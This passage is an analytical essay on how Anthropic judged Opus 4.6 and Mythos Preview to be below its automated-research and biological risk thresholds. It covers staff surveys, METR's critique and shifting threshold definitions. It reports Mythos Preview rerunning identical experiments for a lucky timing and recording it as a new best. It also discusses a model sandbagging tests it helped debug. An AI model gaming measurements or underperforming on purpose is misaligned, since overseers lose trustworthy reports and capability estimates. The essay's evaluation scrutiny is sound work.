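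The table shows some of its scores, which come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month and from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. For the *System Card*, Anthropic reran some tests after finding a bug that limited how much text the model could process at once.

| Test | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems | over 50% solved | 47% |
| Speeding up a piece of code, with the standard scaffold | 300 times faster | 190 times |
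| The same task, with an experimental scaffold | 300 times faster | 427 times |
| Small research projects modelled on Anthropic's own | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

Opus 4.6 missed the pass mark on the software problems by three points. Anthropic had set that mark for a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and had already taken the precautions for that checkpoint. On the second task, the model achieved well over a 300-fold speed-up, the level Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anyone relying on the software score alone would have concluded that the model couldn't reliably do half a day's programming.

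It did so only with the experimental scaffold. With the standard scaffold, it scored below 200, the score Anthropic equated with eight hours of expert work. The same model therefore appeared able to do less than a day of expert work or more than a week of it, depending on the software around it. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools had been holding back some of the model's ability.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model. It described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross the threshold. Its system card has no figure for the safety margin because Anthropic considered the distance to the threshold unclear.

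### Asking sixteen employees

Because the automated tests were of little use, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The three-month window added a small safety margin, because respondents had to judge a better agent than the one they had used.

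Five of the 16 at first gave answers that pointed towards the threshold. Anthropic contacted all five.

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had good reason to check, because some of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by also judging that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

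The follow-up checked only the answers that implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Several respondents had seen the model finish a week of entry-level work in under a day, with some guidance. If any of them had answered "unlikely" because they misunderstood the threshold, the follow-up would not have caught the mistake.

The staff had doubts because they found that Opus 4.6 was poor at managing an ambiguous task for a week, didn't understand the organisation's priorities, lost track of large bodies of code, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but was limited by its context, tools and scaffolding. This view is as much about the elicitation gap as about the model, and it is in tension with a conclusion that no agent built on Opus 4.6 would succeed.

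Being wrong about the threshold would not have changed the required safeguards much. Opus 4.6 already had the required security. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model so that it would not have to depend on judgements like this one, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had in effect decided to act as though the model might have crossed the threshold, which is a sensible response to a weak inability argument.

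### METR's review

The February Risk Report used the same evidence, again mainly the survey, to support a broader claim. In it, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low" because the model's capabilities were limited. The claim covered fields such as robotics, energy and weapons as well as AI.

METR examined this part of the report from March 2026 and published its findings in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

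The survey's answer options were one of the main problems. The lowest option was that replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was unlikely, which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. The results would have been the same whether every respondent put the chance at 45 percent or at 1 percent. A developer claiming that a risk is very low needs to be able to distinguish between those two cases.

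The questions may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and it placed the key question under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the follow-up conversations could have had a similar effect, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read. It also doubted the respondents' judgment, because its earlier experiment with software developers had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that people could predict the best possible performance of a model they had barely used.

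Anthropic included staff who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This made the sample more representative of the jobs but less informed about the model. That is probably the wrong choice for an inability argument, because the people who have tried hardest to get the model to do difficult work are the most likely to know what it can be made to do.

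METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five whom Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall result, but only someone with access to the unpublished correspondence could have noticed the error.

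### Why partial automation may be enough

METR's most important objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people decided only what to investigate.

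An AI could fail every test of choosing a research direction and still let a company complete about five times as many research projects. Suppose people spend 80 percent of each project carrying it out and 20 percent deciding what to do. If AI does all of the first part almost instantly, each project takes about a fifth of the time.

In this example, the agent's bottleneck is choosing a direction. People do this easily, and the company already employs them to do it, so the agent's failure at this step doesn't protect anyone. METR was uncertain whether it agreed with the inference from "no full automation" to "low risk".

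Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for all automated research, assuming that danger would appear there first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI's performance with experts' in several fields.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence. It had made its own measurements of the model's time horizon on software tasks and had seen early results from MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. People had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible public reports of it automating a dangerous field. Without this evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical.

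Months of public use test elicitation better than any company could, because so many people try so many scaffolds, though they can miss secret uses. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also concerns Opus 4.6, bases some of its confidence on weeks of public use without major incidents. A developer can't use such evidence to justify a release, because the release produces it, so Anthropic didn't have it when deciding to release Opus 4.6. The evidence also doesn't carry over to a more capable model, and METR specified that its review did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced by then.

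The review was also less independent because Anthropic could veto its publication, under a process that it and METR were still trying out. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Mythos Preview and the argument from mistakes

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company planned to focus less on whether individual tests rule a threshold in or out and more on its overall assessment of the risk.

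The threshold for automated research had also changed, and a model now had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Meeting the first condition is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. The second covers the partial automation that METR was worried about.

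Mythos Preview did well enough on the old research tests that Anthropic no longer treated them as evidence that the model was short of the threshold. The model still scored 77 percent on the compiler task, below the pass mark of 90 percent. Anthropic was right not to present this as a step that the model couldn't complete, because nothing suggests that a model needs to pass that particular task to speed up research.

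A new survey of 18 staff gave much the same result as the first. One person thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not follow up. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, compared with 5 of 18 about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered significantly more capable. Because the results barely reflected that difference, such a survey is a poor way to detect when a model becomes able to replace an entry-level researcher.

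Anthropic's main evidence was its staff's everyday experience with the model. They had used it widely since late February, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. Anthropic published three examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate this to outsiders.

In one example, a user asked for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers about how a piece of software behaves, when a single test would have settled the question. In the third, the model was trying to make a program faster and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It then recorded one such measurement as a new best.

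These are recognisable weaknesses, and they say more about research ability than another score would. But Anthropic chose them partly because they were easy to share, and it gave no figures for how often they occur or how often human researchers do the same. (Some human researchers have certainly rerun an experiment until it came out right.)

Failure on an intermediate step is weaker evidence of safety if the failure is spurious, meaning that better prompting or feedback would fix it. The second mistake looks spurious, because the model found the right answer as soon as the user asked it to run a test. But Anthropic, where several employees had worked full-time on such problems for months, did not believe that "more persistent feedback, better elicitation, etc." would generally solve them.

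That is stronger evidence than a transcript alone, since Anthropic had full access to the model and a strong commercial reason to succeed. It supports the claim that nobody could easily fix the model with the methods known in April 2026. It doesn't show that the model would have the same weaknesses after the next round of training.

### Whether AI was already speeding up progress

Anthropic also tried to measure acceleration directly. It combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and compared the index's recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. Anthropic reasoned that if progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up.

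The rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the recent period from the earlier one. Anthropic therefore could not use the measure to rule anything out, and had to argue that AI was not the cause of the increase.

The developer traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers, whom it interviewed, but considered the details too sensitive to publish. It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so the index couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to its successors. This limitation makes the rise less alarming, but it would also have made the absence of a rise less reassuring.

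Anthropic responded to the problem of partial automation by arguing that research needs computing power as well as people. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

Anthropic doesn't give the formula. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold gain in output doubles the pace, the exponent is about 0.19 (log 2 ÷ log 40). A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30 percent, and the example with five times as many projects would speed it up by about 35 percent.

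This is a serious reply to METR's objection, but it depends on that exponent and on another survey of how productive people feel. With an exponent of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace. An outsider can't tell from the published material how confident to be that the true exponent is well below 0.5.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult to make... legible". Outside testers had found the model a significant step up at AI research. On one unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers were severely short of time, so Anthropic treated their results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

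None of this determined who could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Withholding a model from the public also does little about the risk from automated research, because the research that might accelerate is the developer's own. The decision that matters for that risk is whether to let staff use the model, and Anthropic made it six weeks before publishing its assessment. Anthropic had held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, but the purpose was to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

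### Decisions later in 2026

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, reached the same conclusion about automated research with less confidence again.

| Anthropic's assessment | What would cross the threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 system card, February | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work | Not crossed, but in a "gray zone" |
| Mythos Preview system card, April | Replacing all research staff, or dramatic acceleration such as doubling the pace of progress | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
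| Risk Report, August | Doubling the pace of progress from before AI's help | Not crossed, with less confidence than in earlier reports |

Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic thought its models were accelerating its work, but not enough to meet the threshold. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

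The report also covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best model at the time, Mythos 5. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it, which is a gap if the main worry is research inside the company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the trust that can request an outside review of the report had not done so.

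Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra that month because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. At Anthropic, by contrast, weaker evidence of inability made the company less confident in its conclusion but did not change it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic. OpenAI was deciding whether to give outsiders a model that might help them attack computer systems, and delaying access reduces that risk. Anthropic could have taken an equivalent step only by restricting its own researchers' use of its models. Still, OpenAI's approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an argument from inability requires. A developer that can no longer show that its model is unable to do something can't use that inability as evidence of safety, even if it hasn't found any sign of danger.

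In its later system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, because the model remained "well below" its human researchers and engineers. This compares the model with the whole staff, and Anthropic had already thought in February that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the ability of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks.

### Acting before the threshold

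Anthropic used a safety margin when assessing biological risk in 2025. It ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, either with the internet alone or with a Claude model whose safeguards had been removed. It had set the threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times the internet-only group's score.

| Model | Average score | Ratio to the internet group's 25% | Ratio at the top of the error range |
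|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The last column is a rough calculation that ignores any error in the internet group's score. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, even though the model was below the threshold and everyone who used it still made critical mistakes in their plans. It kept the lighter protections for Sonnet 4. The error ranges support both choices, since only Opus 4 could plausibly have been above the threshold.

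Anthropic has since applied the stronger protections to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might need only the lighter protections. This uses testing efficiently, because a developer needs good evidence for an inability argument only when it intends to rely on that argument.

Readers also need to be able to see how large the margin is. Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming gave a limit for each kind of test, so readers can see how close the models came. Anthropic set no threshold in advance for its staff survey. It expected only that a model at the researcher level would receive "many affirmative responses", which is too vague to measure a margin against.

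### When the threshold moves

Developers can also widen a margin by moving the threshold. In another of Anthropic's biology trials, experts used a model to write a laboratory protocol with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. The groups of experts averaged 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

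Neither model would have crossed the old line, so the change did not alter the result. It did increase Opus 4.5's apparent margin from 1.1 failures to 3.8, though the model was the same. Anthropic said the new figure better reflected the difficulties of working in a real laboratory. That may well be true, given how many novices failed at practical laboratory work in the 2025 randomised trial. The newer model's worse score is also hard to interpret, because its group had three days for the task and the earlier group had four.

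Developers can also change the wording of a threshold. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a literal reading of this threshold, because they made such people more productive in general. It considered that reading too broad and planned to revise the policy. By August, The Next Web reports, the threshold required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

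Anthropic raised the threshold between April and September, so "below the threshold" meant something different in each month. It had openly announced that it intended to change the threshold, and a threshold that nearly every current model crosses can't help decide which models need more protection. But a reader who followed Anthropic's conclusions without the definitions would see one model after another fall below the threshold and not know that this was partly because the standard had risen.

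### Retesting and disclosure

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the assessment. At the pace of progress AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February, a fourfold margin would last through one interval between reports, but not through two six-month intervals.

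The two rules cover different changes. A fixed schedule alone would have missed Mythos Preview, which arrived only about two months after the February report. A rule triggered only by new models would miss an improvement like the experimental scaffold, which more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on the code-speeding task without any change to the model. Even the scheduled reports are slightly out of date when published. The August report covered events up to July 15, according to thezvi.

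Repeating a test helps only if the model can still fail it, so Anthropic reruns its saturated research tests mainly to compare models. METR recommended tracking other signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms and its spending on research. METR also recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or let people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access.

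Some limits of a test are known only because the developer disclosed them. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests of Opus 4.6 and analyse their results. It judged the danger small because it had found no sign that the model had harmful goals. But a model with such goals could have used that access to make itself look less capable. To interpret a low score from such a test, an evaluator would need to know whether a person or the model had last edited the test's code.
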